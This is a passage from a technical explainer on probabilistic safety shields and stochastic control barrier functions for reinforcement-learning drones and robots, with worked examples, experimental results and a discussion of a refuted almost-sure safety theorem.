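| Smaller drone, greedy, 5% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 0.1%, 21% | 4.9%, 25% | 5.0%, 26% |
| Smaller drone, greedy, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | **24.0%**, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
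| Smaller drone, timid, 1% | 1.4% | 0%, 55% | 0.2%, 73% | 0.9%, 81% | 1.0%, 83% |
| Smaller drone, random, 20% | 96.2% | 0%, 72% | 5.2%, 84% | 0%, 72% | 0%, 72% |
| Larger drone, greedy, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

Bold figures exceed the limit. The additive threshold shield often blocked either nothing or too much. In the power management model it allowed every choice of the greedy agent, which ran out of battery as often as it did without a shield. On the smaller drone with a 5% limit, it blocked almost as much as the classical shield. It did better than the proven shields in some cases, such as the larger drone with a 20% limit, where it allowed 92% of choices and still met the limit. But its definition did not guarantee that it would meet the limit, so an operator could only find out by calculating the result for that agent.

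On the two-leg flight, the smaller greedy drone failed on 16% of its flights under the optimistic shield, even though the limit was 1%. The pessimistic shield met every limit but was hardly more permissive than the classical one.

The online and offline shields always met the limit, and the online shield allowed almost as many choices as the offline one, so collecting a log beforehand gained little. Their improvement over the classical shield depended on the agent. For the greedy agent on the smaller drone model, the offline shield allowed three times as many choices as the classical shield with a 20% limit. With a 5% limit, it raised the share of choices allowed from 21% to 26%. The random agent on the same model saw no gain. One probable reason is that a random agent seldom repeats a long sequence of moves, so a rule about one exact history rarely applies again.

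Heck and colleagues therefore also built shields that ignore the history and decide by the current state alone. Each rule then applies more often, but a state must have the same rule whatever risks the agent took to reach it. For the greedy agent in the corridor with a 10% limit, this shield allowed only 2% of choices, compared with 20% for the shield that used the history. For the random agent on the smaller drone, the shield without history was the better choice, allowing 81% at a limit of 20%.

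The shields were fast enough for a drone that makes one decision a second. Including simulation time, the classical shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 decisions a second, the offline shield 1,600 to 2,300 and the online shield 700 to 1,800. The online shield slows down as episodes get longer, because each history contains more choices. On the smaller drone model it handled 2,200 decisions a second with episodes of 10 steps and 300 with episodes of 200. The offline and online shields needed up to about 430 megabytes of extra memory, and the classical shield needed at most 11. The offline shield usually came close to its final permissiveness after about 40,000 steps of data, but it needed more with the greedy agent on the smaller drone model.

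### What grid models with known probabilities can show

The model has only 1,859 states, so a computer can calculate the failure probability exactly instead of estimating it from a sample of flights. This makes the comparison between the shields more reliable than tests on real drones could be. If the failure probability reaches 24% under a 20% limit, the shield is at fault, because the model's probabilities are correct by definition. The proofs hold for any agent, including one trying to crash.

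For the same reason, the experiments cannot show how a shielded drone would perform in real wind. If the true risk of each shortcut and of the landing in the two-leg flight is 12% instead of 10%, a drone that takes the one shortcut the shield allows fails with probability 22.6%. This is above the 20% limit, even though the shield worked as designed. Such errors matter more at realistic limits, which are much lower. Nobody would operate a parcel drone that crashes on one flight in a hundred, and a limit of one in a million is only meaningful if the model's probabilities for its rarest events are accurate to a similar degree. The next section covers how to estimate these probabilities from data.

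Model size is a less fundamental obstacle. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle models with billions of states, mostly by leaving out whatever does not affect safety, but that real applications may need far more. Shields that depend on the history require more computation, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with the length of the flight. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) moved beyond grids and used both classical and probabilistic shields in simulated cars. One prevented collisions with pedestrians during automated parking, and another accounted for the delay before the car observes an event.

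Permissiveness is also an indirect measure of what an operator loses by using a shield. Heck and colleagues counted the choices the shields allowed, not the parcels the drones delivered. A shield that overrules a greedy drone three times in four may slow its deliveries or prevent them entirely. The agents in these tests had also finished learning before the shield was applied. An agent that trains with a shield can adapt to it, as the Pac-Man agent did, and may find high-reward routes that the shield allows. The usual proof that learning still settles on a good policy requires the shield's corrections to stay the same over time, so it does not directly cover the online shield, which changes after every flight.

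## Shields when the probabilities are learned from data

The shields in the previous section take the probabilities in their model as given, but a drone operator has to estimate them from records of past flights. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test flights on the shortcut ended in a crash. The best estimate of its risk is 10%, but the data do not rule out a true risk of nearly 12%. An error of that size was enough to break the 20% limit on the two-leg flight. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield that allows for such errors. They replace each probability with an interval and require the limit to hold for every value in it.

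### From samples to intervals

They use the Clopper-Pearson interval, a method from 1934. Let τ be the accepted chance that the interval misses the true risk. The upper end of the interval is the risk at which so few crashes would have only a τ/2 chance of occurring, and the lower end is the risk at which so many would. With 100 crashes in 1,000 flights and τ = 5%, the interval runs from 8.2% to 12.0%. If none of *N* flights crashed, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is

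*u* = 1 − (τ/2)<sup>1/*N*</sup>

At 95% confidence, no crash in 20 flights therefore leaves a risk of up to about 17%, and none in 1,000 leaves about 0.4%.

One wrong interval can invalidate the whole shield, so all the intervals must be correct at once. By Boole's inequality, dividing the 5% error probability among them is enough. One of the test models is a grid of 225 cells with five actions. If any cell might follow any other, the model has 225 × 225 × 5 = 253,125 probabilities, and each gets a τ of about one in five million.

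| Samples, none of them a crash | Highest remaining risk, one interval | Highest remaining risk, 253,125 intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 1.6% |
| 20,000 | 0.018% | 0.081% |

Dividing the 5% into a quarter of a million parts makes the bounds for large samples only about four times as high, because they depend on the logarithm of τ. An operator can therefore ask for more than 95% confidence with only a modest increase in these bounds, and probably should. At 95%, one data set in twenty may produce a shield with no guarantee, so a 1% limit on failure during the flight guarantees only about 6% once the chance of unrepresentative data is included. Cutting the 5% to one in a million would raise the large-sample bounds in the right-hand column by about two thirds.

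### Transitions that nobody has seen

The upper end *u* is never zero, however many samples there are. If a crash can't be ruled out after any action, then an action tried 1,000 times without a crash could still have a 0.37% crash risk, and a drone that took 1,000 steps at that risk would crash with probability 97.5%. No shield could then guarantee much safety over a long run, even if every action were in fact harmless.

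Data alone cannot show that an unobserved outcome is impossible, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add one of two assumptions. The first is that the designer knows which states can follow which, for example that a drone cannot cross the town in one second. The second is that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. If the lower ends of the intervals for the observed outcomes add up to more than one minus this minimum, the remaining probability is too small for another outcome.

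An action that always had the same outcome needs about 370 samples to pass this test at 95% confidence if the minimum probability is 1%, and 3.7 million if it is one in a million. Choosing 1% means assuming that one-in-a-thousand gusts do not exist, which would be hard to defend for a drone.

### A game against the worst probabilities

A robust MDP is an MDP in which each action has a set of possible probabilities for its outcomes. It can be treated as a game in which the agent picks an action and an adversary then picks the probabilities from that action's set. This adversary is weaker than the classical shield's opponent, which could pick the outcome itself. Suppose a gust pushes the drone to the zone's edge with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the risk of failure is 20% from there and 2% otherwise. The adversary picks 30%, so the risk is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%.

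To build the shield, the designer first computes an inductive value function, which gives every state *s* a number β(*s*) between 0 and 1. States that already break the safety property get 1. For every other state,

β(*s*) ≥ min<sub>*a*</sub> max<sub>*P*</sub> E<sub>*P*</sub>[β(*s*′)]

where *a* ranges over the actions, *P* over the probabilities that the intervals allow, and *s*′ is the next state. In words, some action keeps the average of β from rising, even with the worst probabilities. This is a probabilistic form of Lamport's check that a single step preserves a condition. It makes β(*s*) an upper bound on the failure probability from *s* for an agent that always takes such an action. If the landing on the two-leg flight has a risk of at most 12%, then β can be 12% on both legs, since the safe route adds nothing.

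A β that is too high only makes the shield stricter, but one that is too low makes it unsafe. The usual backward calculation approaches the true risk from below, so stopping it early gives a value that is too low. For this reason, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced this kind of shield for models with known probabilities, uses a variant that also computes upper bounds.

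### The budget rule

The agent carries a risk budget *y*, which starts at the limit for the whole run. At each step it proposes an action and also declares a budget for every state it might reach next. The shield accepts the proposal if two conditions hold:

- The budget declared for each next state is at least β of that state.
- The average of the declared budgets is at most *y*, even with the worst probabilities in the intervals.

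A crash has a β of 1, so its declared budget must be 1. Suppose the data allow a crash risk of up to 12% on the shortcut and again on landing, and the limit is 20%. If the drone takes the first shortcut, the worst-case average is at least 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.12 = 22.6%, so the shield blocks it. The shield would allow the drone to choose at random, taking the shortcut with probability 3/4 and the safe route otherwise, because that lowers the average to 19.9%. With ten times as much data and the same crash rate, the upper bounds on both risks fall to about 10.6%, and the drone can take the shortcut on 99% of its flights. If both risks were known to be exactly 10%, it could take one shortcut on every flight.

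The budget can also grow during a run. An agent that assigns a small budget to an unlikely branch can assign larger budgets to the others, as long as the average across branches does not rise.

The rule keeps the whole run within the limit because, for every *n*, a drone with budget *y* fails within the next *n* steps with probability at most *y*.

1. For *n* = 0, the drone can only have failed if it is already in a failed state, where its budget is 1. Otherwise the probability is 0.
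2. Suppose the claim holds for *n* steps. After one step, the drone is in a state with some declared budget, and from there it fails within *n* more steps with at most that probability. Its chance of failing within *n* + 1 steps is therefore at most the average of the declared budgets, which is at most *y*.

The starting budget equals the limit, and the argument works for every *n*, so the limit holds for a run of any length. (In the language of the next section, the budget is a supermartingale.) The agent also always has a permitted action, because it can declare β as the next budgets, and the action that satisfies the inequality for β is then permitted.

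All of this is true for any probabilities the adversary picks. If every interval contains the true value, the true probabilities are among the adversary's options, so the limit holds for the real system too.

### Is this compatible with the impossibility theorem?

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is sound, meaning that every policy that follows the rule meets the limit. They also prove that, if β is exact, every policy that meets the limit for all the allowed probabilities can follow the rule. This seems to contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem that no shield can be both safe and permissive.

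The two results concern shields with different information. Under the definition that Heck and colleagues use, a shield's decision depends only on the history so far and the agent's current choice. The budget shield also receives the declared budgets, which contain information about branches that the flight may never reach. In Heck and colleagues' two-street example, with its certain crashes and 50% limit, if the shield is given that the two streets are equally likely, the agent can declare the following before the wind determines the street:

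| What the agent intends | Budget for North Street | Budget for South Street | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut on North Street only | 100% | 0% | 50% | Accepted |
| Shortcut on South Street only | 0% | 100% | 50% | Accepted |
| Shortcut on each street half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | Accepted |
| Shortcut on both streets | 100% | 100% | 100% | Rejected |

The shield can now distinguish the agents that looked identical on North Street. The proof that every safe policy can follow the rule works the same way. For each possible next state, the policy declares its own worst-case failure probability from there on, and these numbers always average to no more than the current budget.

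So the theorems are compatible, and the impossibility result still holds. An agent might declare 50% for each street but then always take the shortcut on North Street and never on South Street. It would crash on half of its flights, which meets the limit, but the shield would still interfere. The shield leaves a policy that meets the limit unchanged only if the policy's declarations match its behaviour.

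Once the agent has declared 30% for North Street and 70% for South Street, the budget shield acts like the previous section's saturated shield with that split. But the agent chooses the split again on each flight, before the wind determines which street it reaches, so it cannot wait to see the street and then claim the whole allowance there.

However, the method requires the agent to know how risky its own future behaviour is in every branch. Operators found this too hard to calculate for trained neural networks in the first place, so the method is better suited to agents that train with the shield than to agents that someone else has already trained.

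When β is slightly too high, the shield excludes some safe policies. However, if β exceeds its exact value by at most *d*, and the limit exceeds β at the start by *g*, then for every safe policy there is a permitted one whose runs differ from the safe policy's with probability at most *d* / (*d* + *g*). With *d* = 0.1%, this bound is about 2% when *g* = 5% and 50% when *g* = 0.1%, so a limit close to the lowest achievable risk needs a very accurate β.

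### Tests in games and a media stream

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested the idea with known probabilities. The shielded agents stayed within their safety limits, between 0.1% and 5%, throughout training on every task, and they earned more than agents trained with two standard methods for constrained learning. However, they sometimes learned slowly. On a grid where the direct route ran close to lava, the unshielded agent learned almost at once to go straight ahead, while the shielded agent took much longer to find the bridge.

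Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used three kinds of task, each in two versions:

- In Pac-Man, one ghost heads for the player 40% of the time and otherwise moves at random. The limit on being caught is 5%, or 50% in a version where a tenth of the player's moves go astray. Leaving out the coins, which could be arranged in up to 268 million ways, reduces the shield's model to 4,624 states.
- In the grid world, the agent must reach coloured goals without slipping onto a bomb, with a 50% limit. In the other version, an agent that touches a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more, with a probability of at least 99%.
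- In media streaming, the agent keeps a buffer of 20 packets from running empty. It may use the fast setting at most 50 times in 100 steps, or, in the other version, it must keep a randomly changing danger level below a threshold. Both limits are 50%.

The team sampled every action in every state of a simulator between 10 and 20,000 times, built the intervals at an overall confidence of 95%, and trained an agent under the resulting shield. They compared this shield with one that used the true probabilities and one that used point estimates, meaning the observed frequencies. Each result is an average over three training runs with different random seeds, each evaluated on 15 episodes.

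The shield built on point estimates often broke its limit with small and moderate samples, although its agents earned high rewards, for example in Pac-Man. The robust shield kept to the limits, but its agents earned less when there were few samples. In the slippery version of Pac-Man, the team could not build the robust shield from the smallest samples because β at the start was above the limit. As the samples grew, its agents' rewards approached those earned with the shield that used the true probabilities.

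Some point estimates of risk are too high and others too low, but an agent that maximises reward exploits the ones that are too low. Suppose a drone has five shortcuts, each with a true crash risk of 5%, and the operator tests each one 20 times. Any single shortcut has a 36% chance of showing no crash, so there is an 89% chance that at least one will have an estimated risk of zero, and the agent will learn to use it.

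The evaluation ran only 45 episodes per setting. Even if none had ended in failure, that would rule out only failure rates above about 6%, so it could not confirm a limit of 5% or 1%. The evidence that the robust shield is safe comes mainly from the proof. The failures of the point-estimate shield are more informative, because a few episodes can reveal a large violation.

The tested version also did not let the agent divide its own risk. A fixed rule added the same margin to β for every possible next state, as large as the budget allowed. This can make the shield stricter. In the version of the street example with a 1% limit, 0.5% of flights reach each street. An agent that declares its own budgets can reserve 100% for North Street and take the shortcut there every time. The fixed rule gives every branch a margin of about 0.5%, including the 98.5% of flights that arrive safely and do not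 need it, so the drone may take a shortcut only once in every 200 visits to a street. The proof that the shield excludes almost no safe policies does not cover this simplification, and the experiments do not show whether an agent could learn to declare good budgets.

### Collecting the data safely

Sampling each action 20,000 times in each cell of the grid world takes 22.5 million simulated moves, many of them next to bombs. A real drone would have to crash to collect such data. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that an operator who already has a safe policy could use it to gather the data, but such a policy may rarely try the actions whose risks the operator most needs to know.

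In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes from data the agent collects while it learns. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible. Their shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. The shield does not track the risks already taken, so it does not limit the total risk over a run.

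A cautious shield can prevent its own improvement by blocking actions it has little data on, since blocked actions produce no new data. Brorholt and colleagues therefore have the agent pick a random action in 5% of steps, whether or not the shield allows it. This makes training somewhat less safe but provides data the shield would otherwise not get.

They also compared robust shields with optimistic ones, which assume the best probabilities in each interval. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks it and an optimistic one allows it. Although robust shields are stricter, they were not safer in a simulated aircraft encounter. The agent found a mediocre route early and used it often, so the route's intervals became narrow and it looked safer than routes with little data. The robust shield then kept the agent on that route. With the default settings,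 the final policy in this task failed in about 8% of episodes.

A shield must also look far enough ahead. In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding, risky one, each 100 steps long. Shields that looked 75 or fewer steps ahead let it take the risky road, where it failed 40% of the time. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, it never failed. The budget rule has no fixed lookahead, because β covers the rest of the run.

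Most of these experiments used intervals that start from a prior guess and shift as data arrive, with the guess counting as a few observations. Suppose the guess is a crash risk of 5% to 15% and counts as 5 to 10 observations. After 10 crashes in 100 flights, the interval is 9.5% to 10.5%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval is 4.9% to 17.6%. The narrower interval makes the shield usable sooner but is not guaranteed to contain the true risk.

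### When the world changes after the data are gathered

A confidence interval describes the conditions under which the samples were collected. The robust shield still tolerates some drift, because the adversary may pick different probabilities at every step. The crash risk can therefore vary anywhere within its interval during a run without breaking the guarantee.

More data shrink this tolerance. Suppose winter raises the true risk of both the shortcut and the landing from 10% to 12%. The shield built from 1,000 flights already allowed for 12%, so its drone fails with probability 19.9%, within the 20% limit. The shield built from 10,000 flights allowed for only 10.6%. Its drone takes the shortcut on 99% of flights and now fails with probability 22.5%. The operator with more data is worse off because the extra flights reduced the statistical uncertainty but gave no information about the coming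 winter. An operator who expects drift should widen the intervals by the amount of change that seems plausible. The operator has to judge that amount, since more summer flights cannot show how much the risks will change.

Another response is to keep learning. Brorholt and colleagues assume a static environment, but they take their shifting intervals from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which reports that the intervals are also effective when the environment may change. Any such method needs time to detect a change, and until it does, the shield enforces a limit computed for the old conditions.

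## Robots with noisy continuous motion: barrier functions

The shields in the last two sections choose among a few actions in a model with a limited number of states, but most robots move continuously. A wheeled robot can drive at any speed in its range and stand anywhere on the floor. For such robots, a safety filter does the shield's job by changing a command only as much as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function to measure how far the robot is from breaking its safety property, and they limit how fast that margin may shrink.

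### A limit on how fast the slack may shrink

A control barrier function *h* gives every state a number that is zero or more if the state is safe and negative if it is not. For the drone flying towards the closed zone, the slack from the first section works, which is the distance to the zone minus the stopping distance. In every safe state, some available command must also satisfy

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*h*

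With 6 metres of slack, the drone may lose slack at no more than 6 metres per second. The permitted rate falls as the slack does, so at worst the slack decays exponentially and never reaches zero. At 12 metres per second, with acceleration *a*, the drone loses slack at 12 + 3*a* metres per second, which gives these limits:

| Distance to the zone | Slack | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
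| 42 m | 24 m | 4 m/s² |
| 30 m | 12 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 24 m | 6 m | −2 m/s² (half braking) |
| 18 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² (full braking) |

Distance to the zone alone would not work as a barrier function, because a drone can be outside the zone but already unable to stop before entering it.

A digital controller acts in steps, so the condition becomes *h*(next state) ≥ α *h*(current state), with α between 0 and 1. The filter receives the planned command and solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

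minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>planned</sub>‖², subject to *h*(next state) ≥ α *h*(current state)

Suppose a slow robot can change its speed almost instantly, *h* is its distance to a wall, and it acts ten times a second with α = 0.9. It may then cover at most a tenth of the remaining distance per step, so its speed towards the wall in metres per second cannot exceed its distance in metres. If the planner commands 1 metre per second towards the wall and 1 metre per second along it, the filter changes nothing until the robot is 1 metre away. At half a metre, the filter halves the speed towards the wall and leaves the speed along the wall unchanged. With α = 0.99 the filter would start to slow the robot 10 metres from the wall, and with α = 0.5 only 20 centimetres from it.

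In continuous time, the constraint is usually linear in the command, so a small computer can solve the problem quickly. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* notes that the constraint may not be linear in discrete time, and that sometimes no command satisfies it. When none does, designers let the filter violate the constraint slightly, which weakens the guarantee.

### Supermartingales and a bound for a finite run

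This argument fails under noise because the next state is no longer certain. A filter that lets the robot approach the wall until exactly 90% of the distance remains will overshoot that limit about half the time. The condition can still hold on average, and a supermartingale converts this average condition into a bound on the failure probability.

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its current value. The risk budget in the previous section is one, and so is the money of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games. If the gambler starts with £10 and cannot borrow, the chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 10%. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching £100, which happens with probability *p*. The average final amount is at least £100 × *p* and cannot exceed £10, so *p* is at most 10%. Ville's inequality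 is the general result that a supermartingale that is never negative reaches a level λ with probability at most its starting value divided by λ.

To use it, engineers turn the barrier function upside down. Let *B* be a measure of danger that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If *B* never rose on average, the failure probability would be at most its starting value, for a run of any length. That is too much to ask of most robots. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*, cite an older result that no such function exists on a bounded set where the noise never vanishes. So the usual condition lets the expected value of *B* grow by up to *c* per step. The bound for a run of *N* steps follows:

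1. Let *W* be the current value of *B* plus *c* for each step still to come.
2. In one step, *B* grows by at most *c* on average and the reserve for later steps falls by exactly *c*. *W* is therefore a supermartingale, and it is never negative.
3. If the robot enters an unsafe state during the run, *B* is at least 1 there, so *W* is too.
4. By Ville's inequality, this happens with probability at most the starting value of *W*, which is *B*(start) + *cN*.

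### What a loose proof costs

Suppose a robot tries to follow the centre line of a corridor, and *x* is its distance from that line in metres. At each step the controller removes a tenth of the error and noise adds a new one:

*x*′ = 0.9*x* + noise

The noise is normally distributed with variance 0.01, so its standard deviation is 10 centimetres. The robot starts on the centre line, and any position more than 1 metre from it is unsafe. With *B* = *x*², the expected next value of *B* is 0.81*x*² + 0.01. The expected growth is largest on the centre line, so *c* = 0.01. For a run of 100 steps, the bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe position is 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1, which gives no safety guarantee.

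*A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019), by the same team, gives a sharper bound that also accounts for the controller's pull towards the centre. In the example, the margin 1 − *x*² keeps at least 99% of its value on average at each step. If failed runs count as having zero margin, the average margin after 100 steps is at least 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37. The margin is never above 1, so at least about 37% of runs are still safe, and the failure probability is at most about 63%.

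The true figure is near 0.1%. After the first few dozen steps, the robot's position has a standard deviation of about 23 centimetres, so the edge of the safe region is 4.4 standard deviations away. The chance that the robot is outside the region at any one step is about 1 in 75,000. By Boole's inequality, the chance that it is outside at least once in 100 steps is at most 0.13%.

An operator who relies only on the proof needs either a wider corridor or a shorter run. To prove a failure probability of at most 1% over 100 steps with the 63% method, the corridor would have to be ten times as wide. With the current corridor, the method could prove that bound for only one step.

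The choice of barrier function matters as much as the inequality. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura, 2025) replaces the usual linear relation between *h* and *B* with a curved one, which keeps *B* small until the robot is close to the edge. In the corridor, this could mean using *x*⁴ instead of *x*². The largest expected growth per step then falls from 0.01 to about 0.002, and even the simple bound falls to 20%.

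| Method | Bound on failure over 100 steps | Half-width needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value plus *cN*, with *x*² | 100% | 10 m |
| Product bound, with *x*² | 63% | 10 m |
| Starting value plus *cN*, with *x*⁴ | 20% | 2.1 m |
| Adding up the exact risk of each step | 0.13% | 0.9 m |

The exact calculation is possible only because the system is simple. For a legged robot near several obstacles, nobody can write down the distribution of positions, but we may still be able to check a condition on the next step. Santoyo and colleagues search for suitable polynomials by computer. Higher-degree polynomials usually give tighter bounds but take longer to find. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* likewise searches for the barrier function that proves the highest probability of safety.

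A one-sided bound is not enough to tell whether 63% reflects real danger or a weak proof. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) proves upper bounds on the probability of staying safe. Together with the usual lower bounds, these give an interval that contains the true probability. Earlier conditions of this kind required a bounded barrier function. On an unbounded region, the only bounded polynomials are constants, which give useless bounds. The paper removes this requirement.

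### Why unlimited noise rules out safety for ever

A bound of *cN* grows with the length of the run, and better mathematics cannot always avoid this. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* gives an example in which the controller can move the robot anywhere at each step, but normal noise with standard deviation 1 then shifts it. The robot must stay within 1 of the origin. Even with the best command, which is always to aim for the origin, the robot lands outside the safe region about 32% of the time at each step. After ten steps, only about 2% of runs are still safe, and the share falls towards zero as the run continues.

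*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) states too broadly that any unbounded noise makes lasting safety impossible. The argument works when the chance of failure at each step cannot fall below some fixed positive level, as in a bounded safe region with constant noise. A robot that can keep moving further from the danger, or land and switch off like the drone in the first section, can make its later risks so small that their total stays below 1, which leaves some chance that it never fails.

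If the noise has a firm limit, it is possible to guarantee safety forever. In the corridor, suppose the noise never exceeds 10 centimetres. A robot at the edge then moves to at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 metre from the centre, so it never leaves. But if the limit is 30 centimetres, which is three standard deviations of the original noise, the robot could drift up to 3 metres from the centre. Guaranteeing safety would then require a corridor more than three times as wide as the one needed for a 1% risk over 100 steps.

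### A theorem that promised too much

A continuous-time controller reacts to every movement at once, which might seem to avoid the problem. Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, claimed that a simple condition then guarantees safety for all time with probability one. It applies to "zero" barrier functions, also called zeroing barrier functions, which fall to zero at the edge of the safe region, as the drone's slack does. The condition is the one from the start of this section, with the expected rate of change in place of the actual one:

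expected rate of change of *h* ≥ −*h*

In *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, Clark and Fan (2023) refuted the claim with a simple system that has no controller. (Clark is an author of both papers.) A point moves along a line by Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and the safe region is everything from zero upwards. If *h* is the position, its expected rate of change is zero, which is at least −*h* at every safe point, so the condition holds. Yet if the point starts at 1 and its position has a standard deviation of 1 after one second, it has a 32% chance of crossing zero within one second and a 92% chance within 100 seconds.

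The error is in an induction. Clark's proof picks a level near the edge, lists the times when *h* crosses it upwards and downwards, and correctly shows that a lower bound on *h* holds between each listed time and the next. This covers the whole run only if the list extends to arbitrarily late times. But a Brownian path that touches a level crosses it infinitely often in the next instant, so all the listed times coincide and the intervals between them have zero length. Lamport's induction for computer programs doesn't have this problem because each step takes the program further along its run.

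Clark had also simulated a group of agents avoiding one another, and they reached their destinations safely. Finite simulations could not have shown that the claim was false, because it covered all time. Five later works listed by So and colleagues relied on the claim.

Some of the theory survived. Clark's paper has a second theorem for "reciprocal" barrier functions, which grow to infinity at the edge of the safe region. Its proof uses the same kind of induction. So and colleagues could neither repair that proof nor find a counterexample, so they proved the theorem in a different way. From it they derived a corrected condition for zero barrier functions:

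expected rate of change of *h* ≥ σ²/*h* − *h*² α₃(*h*)

Here σ is the strength of the noise in *h*, and α₃ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. Near the edge the second term approaches zero, and the controller has to push the robot inwards at a rate of about σ²/*h*. If the noise alone would spread the robot's position by 10 centimetres in a second, the required push is 0.1 metres per second at 10 centimetres from the edge, 1 metre per second at 1 centimetre and 10 metres per second at 1 millimetre.

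The push must grow without limit near the edge, but that alone doesn't guarantee safety. If it grows only like 1/√*h*, the robot can still reach the edge, as So and colleagues show. A push of σ²/(2*h*) is enough to prevent this. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) had also found that the commands must be unbounded at the edge, and proposed barrier functions that need less effort.

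No motor can deliver such a push, and no digital controller reacts instantly, so the surviving theorem does not guarantee that a real robot stays safe for ever. Clark's original condition can still be used to bound the failure probability over a stated period. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) treats the two aims separately. It gives conditions for safety with probability one and uses another barrier function to calculate a probability of staying safe.

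### Using the size of the noise: Freedman's inequality

Ville's inequality depends only on averages, so it gives the same answer for a robot that drifts gently and one that lurches. It also needs a barrier function *h* with an upper limit, and the distance to an obstacle has none. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* replaces it with Freedman's inequality, which has two other requirements. In any step, *h* can end up at most δ below its expected value, and its variance is at most σ². For a controller that keeps the expected value of *h* from falling, the probability of failing within *K* steps is at most

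(*V* / (*m* + *V*))<sup>*m*+*V*</sup> e<sup>*m*</sup>

where *m* = *h*(start)/δ and *V* = σ²*K*/δ².

Suppose a barrier function *h* can be at most 10 and starts at 5, and at each of 100 steps it can end up at most 1 below its expected value. Ville's inequality then gives an upper bound of 50% on the probability of leaving the safe set, whatever the variance.

| Standard deviation of *h* per step | Ville | Freedman |
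|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 63% |

The new bound is much better when the noise is usually small compared with its worst case, and worse when it is not. It does not strictly apply to the corridor example, because normally distributed noise has no largest value.

The paper tests the bound on a system much like the corridor robot, *x*′ = 0.99*x* + noise, with *h* = *x*. The noise never exceeds 1, and the runs last up to 400 steps. The paper tries three kinds of noise, including a lopsided one with a large drop one time in six. In 1,000 simulated runs with each kind, the bound stayed above the observed failure rate. The bound is also more informative than worst-case analysis. If the system starts at the edge of the safe region and the noise is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the worst case within 100 steps is a fall to about −63, but by Freedman's inequality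 the chance of falling below −30 is at most about 3%.

The bound weakens quickly in longer runs. For 200 steps, the same formula gives 63%, although the true chance is negligible because the standard deviation of *x* never exceeds about 4.1. The proof allows for *h* to shrink by 1% at every step, which leaves little of the margin by step 200. The paper also compares the bound with 5,000 simulated runs of a simplified two-legged robot walking past a round obstacle, and concludes that the bound is not necessarily tight.

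### A limit on the risk of each step

Mestres and colleagues put the probability into the filter's condition. At each step, *h*(next state) ≥ α *h*(current state) must hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the permitted risk per step. A robot that meets this condition at every step stays safe for *H* steps with probability at least (1 − δ)<sup>*H*</sup>, because the risk compounds as it did in the first section.

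The filter can check the condition without the full noise distribution, but it must then allow for the worst distribution consistent with what the designer knows. If the designer knows only the mean and variance, the mean must exceed the required value by √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations, which is 3 for δ = 10% and almost 10 for δ = 1%. If the designer also knows that the distribution is normal, 1.3 and 2.3 standard deviations are enough.

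The researchers simulated a four-legged robot in a corridor 1 metre wide, with sideways noise at each step. They compared an older filter, which constrains only the expected value of *h*, with four ways to check the condition. As the noise grows, each filter eventually fails to find a command that satisfies its condition.

| What the filter uses | Noise at which it finds no valid command | Computing time per step |
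|---|---|---|
| Mean and an upper limit | 0.03 | 3.5 ms |
| Mean and variance | 0.16 | 3.8 ms |
| 3,252 samples, averaged | 0.13 | 3.9 ms |
| 113 samples, all of which must pass | 0.21 | 80 ms |
| Expected value only (older filter) | 0.25 | 3.5 ms |

The noise column gives standard deviations in the same units as the robot's position. The older filter worked at higher noise than the others but did not reach their safety level. In general, the filters with fewer violations stopped working at lower noise.

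The guarantee was weak. With δ = 10% over 20 steps, it allows the robot to leave the corridor in up to 88% of runs, and for the two sample-based filters even that bound holds with only 80% confidence. The observed failure rates were far lower. Mestres and colleagues suggest this is partly because their method considers one step at a time rather than the whole path.

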